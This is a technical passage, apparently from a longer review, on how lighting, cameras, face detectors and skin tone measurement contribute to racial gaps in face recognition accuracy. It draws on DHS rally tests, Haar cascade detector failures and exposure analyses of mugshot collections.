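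Lighter skin saturates sooner, but dark skin can also be overexposed, and it is not obvious which group's recognition accuracy falls more. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) discarded the images with the worst exposure scores and recalculated the recognition errors. It concluded that overexposure affected darker-skinned people more and that underexposure affected both groups about equally. This is weak evidence about overexposure because the result depends on how well the scores identified badly exposed images.

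### Film and cameras tuned to light skin

Photographic companies long adjusted their products to light skin. From the mid-1950s, Kodak sent photo laboratories a reference portrait called a Shirley card, named after Shirley Page, the studio model in the first one. Technicians adjusted their printers until her skin looked right. The early cards showed only white women, often with the word "normal", according to GBH's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014). Customers complained that pictures of Black and white people together came out partly under- or overexposed.

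The card governed printing, so it cannot explain every bad portrait. Wessling, in *The "Shirley Card" Legacy*, points out that the procedure did not account for the light in a scene or the person in it. The film also affected portraits, and the media scholar Lorna Roth argues that manufacturers set its limited dynamic range to suit white skin. Kodak began testing film with more Black models in the 1970s and later issued multiracial cards. Roth (2009), in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, argues that the design of digital cameras was also biased toward light skin "until recently".

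### Why face brightness is not skin tone

Many studies of accuracy gaps estimate skin tone from the photographs they test. This is difficult because, in the formula at the start of this section, the recorded signal is a single number that depends on three unknowns. How much of a colour comes from the light and how much from the skin cannot be determined from pixel values alone (Feng et al., 2022, *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*).

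Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) measured the size of the resulting errors in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*. In May 2019, 345 volunteers (181 Black and 164 White) used nine different face cameras under standard office lighting at the Maryland Test Facility. The researchers took colormeter readings from both cheekbones on the same day. They also had photographs of the same people from visits over the previous one to five years. For each image, they averaged the skin pixels and converted the result to the L* scale to compare face brightness directly with skin lightness.

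Each person had about 18 photographs. Between the darkest and the brightest of them, face brightness varied by 38 units on average for Black volunteers and 39 for White volunteers. The average difference between the two groups in these photographs was only 13. (The comparison is a little unfair, since a range over 18 images is bound to be larger than a typical difference between two of them.)

Face brightness in these mixed photographs had a correlation of 0.45 with the colormeter readings, so it accounted for only about 20% of the variation in skin lightness. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the researchers used only images from a single day and subtracted each camera's average brightness. Differences between cameras were the largest source of error.

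It reached 0.92 in the best case, where everyone sat for the same camera in front of the same grey background and the researchers subtracted the background's brightness from the face's. This works because the shade of grey is known. If the background looks too bright in a photograph, the lamp or the exposure is responsible, and the face is too bright for the same reason.

Pangelinan and colleagues examined 150 mugshots of one African American man. Software that rated skin type from I (lightest) to VI (darkest) mostly rated him I to III, because overexposure left highlights on his forehead, nose and cheeks. After the researchers used the grey background to correct the images, most ratings fell between III and V.

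The camera alone can shift a face's apparent lightness across most of the human range. Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* (2022) describes images of one person taken by several cameras on the same day in the same lighting. The lightness of the face ranged from 30 to 71. That is a 6.8-fold difference in light, compared with a 9.3-fold difference between the darkest and lightest faces measured at the facility. The lightest image was also lighter than any face measured there.

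Such errors are common in research datasets. Vemury and Sirotin checked MEDS-II, a NIST collection of mugshots, and found that only about 60% of the images had skin colours within the range measured on real people. The errors may also vary with skin tone. *True to Tone?* (2026) reports consistently larger colour errors for darker skin in an experiment that copied skin colour from photographs onto virtual humans.

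### Skin tone scales and colour charts

The most common alternative to pixel measurements is a set of categories called Fitzpatrick skin types. They describe how skin reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. Dermatologists introduced the first four types in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet light for white patients, and added two for darker skin in 1988. *Gender Shades* brought the types into computer vision in 2018, with human raters assigning them from photographs.

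Howard and colleagues asked volunteers to choose their own Fitzpatrick type, which is closer to medical practice. The answers accounted for 48% of the variation in skin lightness. Self-reported race, with just two categories, accounted for 72%, and both together for 77%. Within either race, Fitzpatrick type was only weakly related to skin lightness, so the types seemed to correlate with lightness mainly because Black and White volunteers chose different ones.

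Race is still not a good general measure of skin tone. The sample had only two groups, and their skin lightness overlapped little. Among the eight ethnic groups that Lu and colleagues compared, typically 89% of the skin samples from one group had a visually indistinguishable match in another. That figure somewhat overstates the overlap, because a close match is easier to find among hundreds of samples from ten parts of the body. But the average lightness of Caucasian, Chinese, Japanese and Arabian participants differed by less than four units, so race is a very poor predictor of lightness among them.

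Researchers and engineers also use printed or digital colour samples. Photographers calibrate cameras with charts of coloured patches, some of which represent skin. The Monk Skin Tone scale, which Google endorses, has ten shades for labelling people in images. Vemury and Sirotin compared several sets of samples with their colormeter readings:

| Samples | Range of L* |
|---|---|
| Measured facial skin | 23–66 |
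| SpyderCheckr 48, two classic skin patches | 36–65 |
| SpyderCheckr 48, five extended skin patches | 25–85 |
| ColorChecker SG, skin patches | 36–77 |
| Monk scale | 15–94 |

In two of the three sets of chart patches, the darkest patch is much lighter than the darkest skin, so a camera adjusted to them could reproduce that skin badly without anyone noticing. The Monk scale's range is too wide, with shades lighter and darker than any face in the sample.

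In *Unifying the spectrum*, Bernat, Bromberg and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions using a different set of skin measurements, the international archive that Lu and colleagues assembled. Only three of the ten Monk shades matched these measurements well, and most charts had very few patches below a lightness (L*) of 50. Common depictions of the Fitzpatrick types are unevenly spaced in lightness, with types I to IV about 10 units apart and types V and VI about 30 apart.

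Bernat and colleagues also found that many of the 138 printed chips in the Pantone SkinTone Guide match skin in daylight but not under a warm bulb. These chips reflect much more deep red light than skin does, and a warm bulb gives off plenty of it. A chart with this fault would give misleading matches indoors.

*Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) presents a better scale, with ten shades based on 2,517 colormeter readings. Cook and colleagues asked 1,747 people to rate their own skin and modelled the ratings using measured skin colour, race and viewing conditions. The models accounted for 61% of the variation in ratings on the new scale, 57% on the Monk scale and 30% on the Fitzpatrick scale. Cook and colleagues were testing their own scale, but Bernat and colleagues also found that its colours fitted real skin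 unusually well.

Human judgement of skin tone remains a problem on any scale. In a second study, 1,523 people rated photographs of eight others. Raters of every race judged White subjects to be lighter than Black subjects with the same measured skin tone. The difference was equivalent to 13 to 18 units of L*, up to almost half the human range. Exposure affected the ratings much less. Two of the cameras differed by about 23 units in the brightness they gave the same faces, but the ratings shifted by the equivalent of only 5 or 6. People evidently use the rest of the picture to allow for the lighting, which a simple average of skin pixels cannot do.

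Light-to-dark scales also leave out hue. Some researchers use the individual typology angle, which combines lightness (L*) with yellowness (b*) but omits redness (a*). The angle is still sensitive to lighting, even in close-up images of skin. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) tested this on synthetic images. For one method that used calibrated colour patches, melanin alone explained 39% of the variation in the angle, while melanin and lighting together explained 70%.

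In *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), Thong, Joniak and Xiang propose measuring skin tone with L* and, separately, skin hue with the hue angle, arctan(b*/a*), which is low for reddish skin and high for yellowish skin. In CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs, they found that about 47% of the faces were light and reddish and only 6% were dark and yellowish.

On a standard set of 1,000 pairs, ArcFace was 95.5% accurate for light skin and 94.4% for dark skin. Within the dark group, accuracy was 92.5% for reddish skin and 96.8% for yellowish skin, the highest of any group. However, these percentages imply only 12 errors in 161 pairs for reddish skin and 4 errors in 124 pairs for yellowish skin.

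Thong and colleagues deliberately measure apparent skin colour, which is the colour in the image, so a warm lamp or poor white balance can move a person from one of their groups to another. Apparent colour reasonably describes what a recogniser receives, but we cannot tell from it whether the skin, the lamp or the camera caused an error.

### How a poor skin measure can make race look like the cause

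Errors in measuring skin tone can change a study's conclusions. Howard and colleagues demonstrated this with invented similarity scores for mated pairs. They gave each of their 345 volunteers a score according to a known rule:

score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × skin lightness + random noise

Age and lightness are in standard deviations, and lightness is the colormeter reading. The rule does not include race, but the researchers then analysed the scores as though they did not know this. They fitted a statistical model that could also include race, and used a standard procedure to keep only the variables that improved the fit enough. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the volunteers.

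| Source of the lightness values in the model | Models that kept lightness | Models that kept race |
|---|---|---|
| Colormeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Photographs from varied cameras and days | 29.2% | 99.6% |

The analysis nearly always found the true cause when it used colormeter readings. When lightness was taken from photographs instead, the analysis nearly always selected race and usually dropped lightness, and the estimated effect of lightness shrank from 0.01 to 0.003.

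The procedure selected race because, among these volunteers, it was the better stand-in for the missing colormeter reading. Race had a correlation of about 0.85 with true skin lightness, while lightness measured from the photographs had a correlation of only 0.45.

A study that finds an effect of race after adjusting for skin tone in photographs may therefore have found an effect of skin lightness. The simulation does not show that this has happened in any particular study, because Howard and colleagues made lightness the cause by design. It also covers only mated scores, so it does not show whether skin lightness contributes to false matches.

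## Cameras and face detectors tested on the same people

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial face recognition systems on volunteers at the Maryland Test Facility, mainly in yearly events called Biometric Technology Rallies, which began in 2018. In these scenario tests, volunteers use complete systems in a simulation of a busy, unattended checkpoint. The results therefore include failures to acquire, and staff can measure the volunteers' skin with a colormeter.

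### Why each volunteer uses every system

Suppose a camera gives darker-skinned volunteers lower mated scores than lighter-skinned ones. The camera may be at fault, but the two groups may also differ in age or hairstyle, or the recogniser may handle their faces differently. To find out, testers can send the same people past a second camera in the same light and give both sets of images to the same recogniser. If the influences simply add up, the people and the recogniser contribute the same amount, f, to both gaps, and each camera contributes an amount of its own:

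gap with camera 1 = f + c₁

gap with camera 2 = f + c₂

Subtracting one gap from the other removes f. If the gaps are 0.08 and 0.02, the difference of 0.06 must come from the cameras. The subtraction doesn't give the value of f, but if one camera has almost no gap, f is probably small. Otherwise, that camera would have to favour darker skin by just enough to cancel f.

Running several face detectors on the same images keeps the people, lighting and camera constant, so any difference in the results comes from the detectors.

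### Eleven cameras and one recogniser

Cook, Howard and colleagues analysed the 2018 rally in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019). Eleven commercial systems photographed 363 volunteers in a controlled environment, and one leading commercial recogniser scored the images. The researchers estimated each person's relative skin reflectance from an enrolment photograph, using the grey-background correction that Howard and colleagues later checked against a colormeter.

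Volunteers with darker skin had lower mated scores and took longer to get through the systems. Age, gender, height and eyewear also mattered, but skin reflectance had the strongest net effect, and it predicted the results better than self-identified race did.

The effect was smaller for the more accurate camera systems and almost negligible for the most accurate one. A large gap in mated scores was therefore avoidable with these volunteers and this recogniser.

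Cook and colleagues report that skin reflectance was the only factor whose effect on accuracy varied between systems. If the best camera had simply raised everyone's scores close to the maximum, the effects of age and eyewear should have shrunk along with the effect of skin reflectance.

### Skin lightness and race in 148 systems

Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera and recogniser from the 2019 rally, which had 422 volunteers, and the 2020 rally, which had 560. They fitted a separate model to the mated scores from each combination. Each model began with eight possible predictors: gender, eyewear, race, eye colour, handedness, age, height and measured skin lightness.

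The researchers then removed predictors in two steps. The first, called the lasso, fits the model with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute sizes of its coefficients. The penalty shrinks all the coefficients and sets the weakest to exactly zero, which drops those predictors. The second step adds or removes one predictor at a time to find the model with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC):

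AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of coefficients and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the scores. An extra coefficient adds 2 to the first term, so it is worth keeping only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

Skin lightness remained in 61% of the final models and race in 6%. Every model that included race also included lightness.

Race may still have been related to scores in the other 94% of systems, where it dropped out of the model because it added little once the model included skin lightness. Race and lightness were so closely related among Howard and colleagues' volunteers that, if lightness alone affected the scores, race by itself would still account for 72% of the variation that lightness explains.

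How reliably the procedure chooses the right predictor depends on the strength of the effect. Suppose lightness explains 10% of the variation in scores among 422 people, so race alone would explain 7.2%. The difference in AIC between a model with only lightness and one with only race is then:

422 × ln((1 − 0.072) / (1 − 0.10)) ≈ 13

That difference clearly favors lightness. If lightness explained only 1% of the variation, the difference would be about 1.2, and chance could easily reverse it.

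The procedure can also select the wrong cause. Some unmeasured feature of the face might vary gradually with ancestry and follow skin lightness more closely than a race label does. Lightness would then remain in the model even if it had no effect of its own. The 148 systems are also not 148 independent tests, because many share a camera, a recogniser or the same volunteers. The 61% figure measures how often lightness mattered, not how large its effect was.

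The same analysis traced part of the gap between men and women to the time between photographs. Men had higher mated scores than women in many systems, and gender remained in 46% of the models when the reference photographs came from earlier days. With reference photographs from the same day, that share fell by more than half. Sirotin and Vemury suggest that women's appearance may change more over time. If so, better lighting would not remove this part of the gap.

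### An effect among Black volunteers only

A year later, Vemury and Sirotin reported a skin tone effect in 85 of 158 combinations, or 54%. Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023) describes a DHS report on the same number of combinations, tested from 2019 to 2021, that puts the share at 57%. The tests involved 949 people, many of whom took part more than once. Eyewear had an effect in 96% of the models, more often than skin tone did.

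Mated scores rose with skin lightness among volunteers who identified as Black or African American, but were unrelated to it among those who identified as White. Because the Black volunteers all gave the same answer to the question about race, a difference in race labels cannot explain why those with lighter skin scored higher.

The lack of an effect among White volunteers has at least two possible explanations. Light skin may already reflect enough light for the camera to record the face well, so reflecting a little more makes no difference. Or the White volunteers may have been too similar to one another for an effect to show.

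Skin reflectance certainly varied less in the lighter-skinned group. In Howard and colleagues' data, a skin lightness (L*) of 52 best separated the two groups. Reflectance rises more than fivefold from the darkest face measured at the facility to that value, but less than doubles from there to the lightest. The published results don't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

A lower mated score does not always lead to a missed match. At the 2021 rally, the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group. The median system missed the rally's target for volunteers with darker skin, and the worst had a 10% difference between skin tone groups.

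The 2022 rally paired four cameras with ten recognisers and sent 575 volunteers past each camera in groups of two or four, according to MeriTalk's *DHS report facial rec results promising despite tech issues*. In Nextgov/FCW's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023), Sirotin says the errors generally came from the cameras. However, the analyses of 148 and 158 combinations cover only mated scores, so they provide no evidence that better cameras would reduce the much larger gaps in false matches.

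### Two kiosks and 624 volunteers

The most detailed of these studies concerns people whom the system fails to capture at all. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) tested two kiosks, System A and System B, that were already in limited use and might be deployed more widely. Each of 624 volunteers stood on a floor marker in front of System A and then System B. Both kiosks found the face automatically, took one picture and checked its quality.

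The System A kiosk failed to acquire a usable image of 2 people (0.32%), and the System B kiosk failed with 44 (7.05%). Both kiosks failed with one person, only System B failed with 43, and only System A failed with one. If the kiosks were equally reliable, chance would produce a split as uneven as 43 to 1 less than once in a billion times.

System B's failures were not spread evenly:

| Characteristic | Group with fewer failures | Group with more failures |
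|---|---|---|
| Race | White: 4.02% | Black: 9.40% |
| Sex | Women: 4.82% | Men: 9.59% |
| Age | 31–45: 4.40% | Over 60: 11.31% |
| Glasses | Without: 3.26% | With: 15.38% |
| Head covering | Without: 4.59% | With: 24.05% |
| Skin lightness (L*) | 53.7–55.2: 0.00% | 21.1–33.4: 17.74% |

Some of these groups are small. The rate for head coverings, for instance, represents 19 failures among 79 people. (The paper's table of counts appears to have its "yes" and "no" columns reversed, because only 79 fits the published rates.)

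The characteristics also overlap, since older people wear glasses more often and race is related to skin lightness. To separate their effects, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of failure while the others stay constant. They began with race, age, sex, height, skin lightness, head coverings and glasses, and kept the set of predictors with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC works like the AIC but has a penalty of ln n per coefficient, where n is the number of people. With 624 people, the penalty is about 6.4, compared with 2 for the AIC.

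Skin lightness, head covering, glasses and age remained in the model, while race, sex and height dropped out. For a person of average age with no glasses or head covering, the model predicted a failure rate of 0.45% for the lightest skin in the sample and 8.03% for the darkest.

The BIC penalizes race more heavily than lightness. The study used three racial categories (Black, White and other), which require two coefficients and therefore add a penalty of about 12.9 points, compared with 6.4 for lightness. The BIC could therefore have excluded race even if race had a modest effect. The result shows that lightness was the better predictor, but it does not rule out some further influence of race.

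### Three detectors on the same images

System B detected faces with software from OpenCV, a free collection of image-processing tools. System A used a proprietary detector that the researchers do not identify. To test whether the detector was the cause, they ran three freely available detectors on System A's images and on the high-quality enrolment photographs of the same volunteers. The first was OpenCV's Haar cascade, the type System B used. The second came from Dlib, another free collection, and relies on the directions of edges in the image. The third was a small neural network, in a version last updated in 2018.

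| Detector | Faces missed in enrolment photographs | Faces missed in System A's images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV Haar cascade | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib | 0.00% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The Haar cascade missed 52 of the 622 faces in System A's images, a rate close to System B's own. The neural network found every one of them, so the images contained enough information to locate the faces. (With no misses in 622 images, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%.)

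The Haar cascade missed only two faces in 624 enrolment photographs of the same people, so dark skin alone does not make it fail. The problem arose with images from a fast, automated kiosk.

For the Haar cascade on System A's images, the regression gave the following equation, where p is the probability that the detector misses the face:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.00 − 1.00 × lightness + 1.46 × head covering + 2.00 × glasses

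Lightness is in standard deviations above or below the average, and the other two terms are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each standard deviation of darker skin multiplies the odds of a miss by e^1.00, or about 2.7. Glasses multiply them by e^2.00, or about 7.4.

| Skin lightness | Predicted misses without glasses | Predicted misses with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest in the sample | 0.28% | 2% |
| Average | 1.8% | 12% |
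| One standard deviation darker | 4.7% | 27% |
| Two standard deviations darker | 12% | 50% |
| Darkest in the sample | 24.34% | 70% |

The study's best-known result, the range from 0.28% to 24.34%, describes the two extremes of the sample, and most people with dark skin fall between them. The highest figure is also imprecise, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The last column is even less certain, because the model has no interaction terms and so applies the same odds multiplier for glasses to everyone, though probably few volunteers had both glasses and very dark skin.

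Dlib's detector had a different weakness, with height affecting its predicted miss rate more than skin tone did. The rate rose from 0.32% for the lightest skin to 5.91% for the darkest, and from 0.02% for the shortest volunteer to 22.80% for the tallest. Age did not remain in the model for either detector, so the age effect in System B may have come from another part of the kiosk.

Cook and colleagues did not run the detectors on System B's images because the missing and rejected pictures would have come disproportionately from people with darker skin. Any test set built from the pictures a kiosk accepts has the same problem, since it excludes people whose pictures the kiosk failed to take or rejected. The evidence that the Haar cascade caused System B's failures is therefore indirect, but the similar failure rates and the similar effects of skin lightness, glasses and head coverings make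 it convincing.

### Why a Haar cascade might miss dark faces

Viola and Jones (2001) introduced the method in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. It became popular because it is very fast. The detector slides a window over the image and decides, at each position and size, whether the window contains a face.

To decide whether a window of the image contains a face, the detector adds up the pixel values in some rectangles and subtracts the total in neighbouring ones. For example, it might compare the strip across the eyes with the cheeks below, because the eye strip is usually darker. It then compares each result with a cutoff learned from example images. The detector groups these comparisons in stages and rejects a window as soon as it fails one. This saves time because most windows contain no face, but a real face must pass every stage to be detected. If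 each of 20 stages independently passed a face 99.9% of the time, 98% of faces would pass them all, compared with 82% if the rate were 99% per stage.

Differences in brightness need not cause failures. *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm* (2014) recommends first normalising the image by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. Halving the brightness of every pixel also halves the average and the standard deviation, so the normalised image is unchanged.

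Cook and colleagues did not investigate why the Haar cascade missed darker faces. Normalisation may fail when only part of the window is dark, although it can compensate when the whole window is darker. For example, in a window divided equally between cheeks and eye strip, the pixel values might be 180 and 120 on a lighter face and 70 and 50 on a darker one. The standard deviations are 30 and 10, so the detector gets the same normalised difference between cheeks and eyes for both faces (60 / 30 = 2 and 20 / 10 = 2).

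Suppose a bright wall with a pixel value of 200 now fills a tenth of the window, and the proportions of the rest stay the same. For the lighter face, the standard deviation rises only from 30 to 32, because the wall is not much brighter than the face, and the normalised difference is still 1.9. For the darker face, the wall is far brighter than the face, so the standard deviation rises from 10 to 43 and the normalised difference falls to 0.5. That could easily be below a cutoff learned mostly from faces with stronger contrast. A shiny highlight on the forehead could have a similar effect.

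Side lighting can also cast a shadow that makes one cheek as dark as the eye above it, so the expected pattern disappears on that side. Noise is another problem in dim images, because dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies random variation along with real detail.

The good results on enrolment photographs fit this account, since the plain grey background had no bright patches. But they do not prove it, because the volunteers also faced the camera directly and took off their glasses and head coverings. *Novel Adaptive Eye Detection Tracking* (2019) offers some further support, reporting that an eye detector that adapts to rapid changes in light performed noticeably better than a standard Haar-like detector. A direct test would use the same faces and change only the background or the direction of the light.

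### Neural detectors can have gaps too

The neural network's perfect result came from pictures of one cooperative person at close range, but a gap can appear with harder photographs. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the faces in 16,256 varied photographs by perceived ethnicity and sex, after removing pictures with very small, blurred or hidden faces. They trained the neural detector YOLOv5 and tested it on images of similar difficulty for each group.

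The detector found Black faces least often. The researchers also trained versions that had seen no faces from one of the groups:

| Group left out of training | Asian faces found | Black faces found | Indian faces found | White faces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Leaving Black faces out of the training data reduced detection of Black faces by two or three percentage points, so training data had some influence, but it cannot be the main explanation for the overall pattern. The version trained without Asian faces detected 92.0% of Asian faces, a higher rate than for any other group. White faces made up about 71% of the full collection but were detected less often than Asian or Indian faces.

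It is unclear whether lighting explains the gap. Moussi and colleagues labelled perceived ethnicity because the lighting made skin tone too difficult to judge, and one person assigned all the labels. The test images were matched for difficulty, but faces from different groups may not have been equally well lit. A face counted as found only if the detector placed its box accurately enough, so some "misses" may be poorly placed boxes.

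Face detection can fail even on images that no camera took. The pain-research paper *SynPAIN* (2025) created artificial face images and analysed them with FaceReader, a program that measures facial expressions. FaceReader failed to find 11.4% of the Black faces, compared with 1.0% of the White, 0.8% of the East Asian and 2.2% of the Middle Eastern faces. No sensor had underexposed these faces, although the image generator may have produced some of them with low contrast.

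### Tests of systems in government use

On January 17, 2025, DHS published a review of eight of its own uses of face recognition and face capture. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was testing a prototype for PreCheck passengers that checks whether a photograph contains a face before trying to match it, and this detection step was again the weakest part. Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* quotes the review as saying that matching "worked well" but that detection was correct only 88% to 97% of the time, depending on skin tone, race, gender and age. MeriTalk adds that detection succeeded less often for volunteers with darker skin.

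TSA responded by letting staff take the photograph manually, which adds two or three seconds, and began evaluating new detection algorithms. Everyone gets through with the manual option, but groups with more failures to acquire need it more often and so can wait longer on average.

Systems already in full operation did much better. DHS tested TSA's identity checkpoint, called CAT-2, on more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024. According to Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), capture and matching each worked more than 99% of the time overall. Matching succeeded for 98% of Black volunteers and more than 99% of White volunteers. In tests of systems used by Customs and Border Protection, matching succeeded for 98% of people with darker skin and more than 99% of those with lighter skin.

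A failure rate of 2% is at least twice a rate below 1%, even though the difference looks tiny when expressed as success rates. But these differences may be due to chance. DHS designed the border tests to detect only differences of 5% or more. If each group had 200 people, for example, failure rates of 2% and 1% would mean four failures in one group and two in the other.

DHS carried out the review under a 2023 directive that required it to test such systems for unintended bias. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that the directive disappeared from the department's website shortly after February 14, 2025.

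### The skin varied but the light did not

These tests provide good evidence that equipment affects how well a system works for people with dark skin. For the same volunteers, the gap between groups was large with one camera and almost absent with another, and one detector failed to find faces in images where another found them. These results don't establish whether light is responsible.

Sirotin and Vemury think skin lightness affects scores through the camera's sensor, and they suggest better lighting as a remedy. But the cameras differed in many ways besides their handling of dark skin, including their lenses, positions, image processing and when they took the picture. Howard and colleagues report that the facility had constant office lighting of 600 lux, so the data cannot show how brighter or dimmer light would affect the scores.

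An experiment with the camera's settings fixed could directly test whether weak signals cause the lower scores. If they do, a person whose face reflects 10% of the light should score about as well at 1,200 lux as an otherwise similar person whose face reflects 20% does at 600 lux. If the darker-skinned person still scored lower, something other than the amount of light would have to explain the difference.

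## Face brightness in pairs of photographs and matching errors

The light was constant in the Maryland tests, but exposure varies in police mugshots. A large collection of mugshots contains enough photographs to sort by brightness and count the matching errors at each level. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2023) did this in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, using MORPH, a collection of mugshots from public records. They considered the brightness of both photographs in each comparison, whereas earlier studies had mostly considered one photograph at a time.

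### Measuring the brightness of a face

The MORPH photographs show people facing the camera against a plain grey background, in nominally consistent indoor lighting. For each photograph, software labelled every pixel as skin, nose, lips, hair and so on. The researchers discarded the eyes, eyebrows and lips, the nose (which often has a shiny highlight) and everything below the nose (where many men have a beard or moustache). That leaves mainly the forehead and upper cheeks. If N skin pixels remain, with greyscale values I₁ to I_N between 0 and 255, then:

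face brightness = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N) / N

| Group | Photographs | People | Average face brightness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | 35,276 | 8,835 | 188.3 | 25.6 |
| Caucasian women | 10,941 | 2,798 | 191.4 | 25.0 |
| African American men | 56,245 | 8,839 | 138.7 | 32.5 |
| African American women | 24,857 | 5,929 | 143.5 | 32.6 |

The African American faces were about 50 levels darker on average, and their brightness varied more. Men and women of the same race differed by less than 5 levels.

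Wu and colleagues also tried the brightness score from a commercial program that checks passport photographs. It gave similar results, but hair seemed to affect the score, so they relied on their own measure.

They then sorted all 127,319 photographs into five bands: the darkest 5%, the next 10%, the middle 70%, the next 10% and the brightest 5%. The paper calls the outer bands under-exposed and over-exposed, but "dark" and "bright" are safer names. The cutoffs are percentiles of this collection, so a well-exposed photograph of very dark skin can count as "strongly under-exposed".

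*Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) tested the reference software for a draft international standard on face image quality. The software's overall quality score did not differ noticeably between skin tones, but its score for average brightness fell as skin got darker.

### False matches in dark and bright pairs

The researchers tested ArcFace and a recent commercial recogniser, which they call COTS-D because its licence bars them from naming it. For each recogniser, they chose the threshold that gave Caucasian men a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 and applied it to every group. They then sorted about 2.6 billion non-mated pairs by the brightness bands of the two photographs. Both people in each pair came from the same group.

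The table gives ArcFace's FMR in percent. A dash marks types of pair with fewer than a million examples.

| Brightness of the two photographs | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both very dark | – | – | 0.0462 | 0.5188 |
| Both dark | – | – | 0.0440 | 0.4872 |
| Both middle | 0.0096 | 0.0359 | 0.0374 | 0.3273 |
| Both bright | 0.0121 | 0.0550 | 0.0919 | – |
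| Both very bright | 0.0255 | 0.1014 | – | – |
| One dark, one bright | 0.0052 | – | 0.0168 | 0.1362 |

Photographs of two different people are more likely to be falsely matched if both are very dark or both are very bright. For Caucasian men, the false match rate in very bright pairs was 2.7 times the rate in pairs of middle brightness. For African American women, the rate in very dark pairs was 1.6 times the rate in middle pairs. The commercial recogniser showed the same pattern, with increases of 73% for Caucasian men in very bright pairs and 50% for African American men in very dark pairs.

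When one photograph was dark and the other bright, the FMR was roughly half the middle rate. (The paper's text gives African American women's rate for these pairs as 0.0168%, which is the men's figure. Its table has 0.1362%, and only that figure fits the 58% decrease that the text reports.)

A plausible explanation is that brightness affects the similarity score in two ways. Very dark and very bright photographs lose some of the detail that distinguishes one face from another. In the paper's example, two people's similarity score was 0.0050 in well-exposed photographs and 0.3389 in dark ones. The embedding also seems to retain some information about the lighting, so two strangers score slightly higher when their lighting is similar and slightly lower when it differs.

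Wu and colleagues found that when one photograph was much brighter than the other, scores fell further for mated pairs than for non-mated pairs. Lower mated scores raise the false non-match rate (FNMR), so different brightness is not an advantage. Mated scores were also lower when both photographs were very dark or very bright. Among African American men, d′ was 9.9 for pairs of medium brightness and 8.9 for very dark pairs. A single threshold therefore gives some pairs a predictably higher error rate than others. A threshold that depends on exposure might partly offset this difference.

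### Measuring lost detail

To test whether lost detail explains these errors, the researchers devised a second measure, the brightness information metric (BIM). It is the average distance between the brightness of a skin pixel and the average brightness of the face:

BIM = Σ |Bᵢ − B̄| × P(Bᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is a brightness level, P(Bᵢ) is the share of skin pixels at that level, and B̄ is the average. If half the skin pixels have a value of 100 and half have 160, the average is 130 and the BIM is 30. If every pixel is saturated at 255, the BIM is 0.

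For African American men, the average BIM was 24.5 in the darkest band, 35.0 in the middle one and 26.8 in the brightest. The other groups had similar figures. Within each group, the BIM was highest in the middle band, and the false match rate tended to be lowest there.

The metric is a crude measure of information about identity. A shadow across one cheek, a highlight on the forehead and random noise all raise it, though none of these helps tell people apart.

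The BIM also cannot explain the gap between groups. In the middle band, it was 34.7 for Caucasian men and 34.5 for African American women, but the women's false match rate was 34 times the men's.

### The range from 160 to 205

The middle band is wide, so Wu and colleagues looked within it for the best brightness. They slid a window 40 levels wide along the scale and calculated the BIM and ArcFace's d′ for the photographs inside it.

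| Window | d′, Caucasian men | d′, Caucasian women | d′, African American men | d′, African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145–185 | 9.15 | 8.40 | 9.93 | 8.36 |
| 160–200 | 9.20 | 8.59 | 10.02 | 8.42 |
| 165–205 | 9.18 | 8.54 | 9.99 | 8.44 |
| 180–220 | 8.97 | 8.31 | 9.88 | 8.51 |

They recommend a range of 160 to 205, which combines the two middle windows. This is a reasonable target, but moving from the best window to the worst reduces d′ by no more than about 0.3, and African American women did best in the brightest window.

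This range contained 62% of the photographs of Caucasian men and 59% of those of Caucasian women, but only 24% of those of African American men and 28% of those of African American women. Wu and colleagues conclude that part of the variation in accuracy between groups appears to come from unequal image quality.

The range is also too narrow for one fixed lighting setup. If the camera uses the sRGB tone curve, a face at level 205 reflects only about 1.7 times as much light into it as a face at level 160. Lu and colleagues measured an average skin reflectance of about 11% in African participants and about 29% in Caucasian participants, which is a 2.6-fold difference. With the same lamp and camera settings, faces with those two reflectances cannot both fall in the range, so the light or exposure would have to be adjusted for each person.

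### How much of the gap in false matches exposure explains

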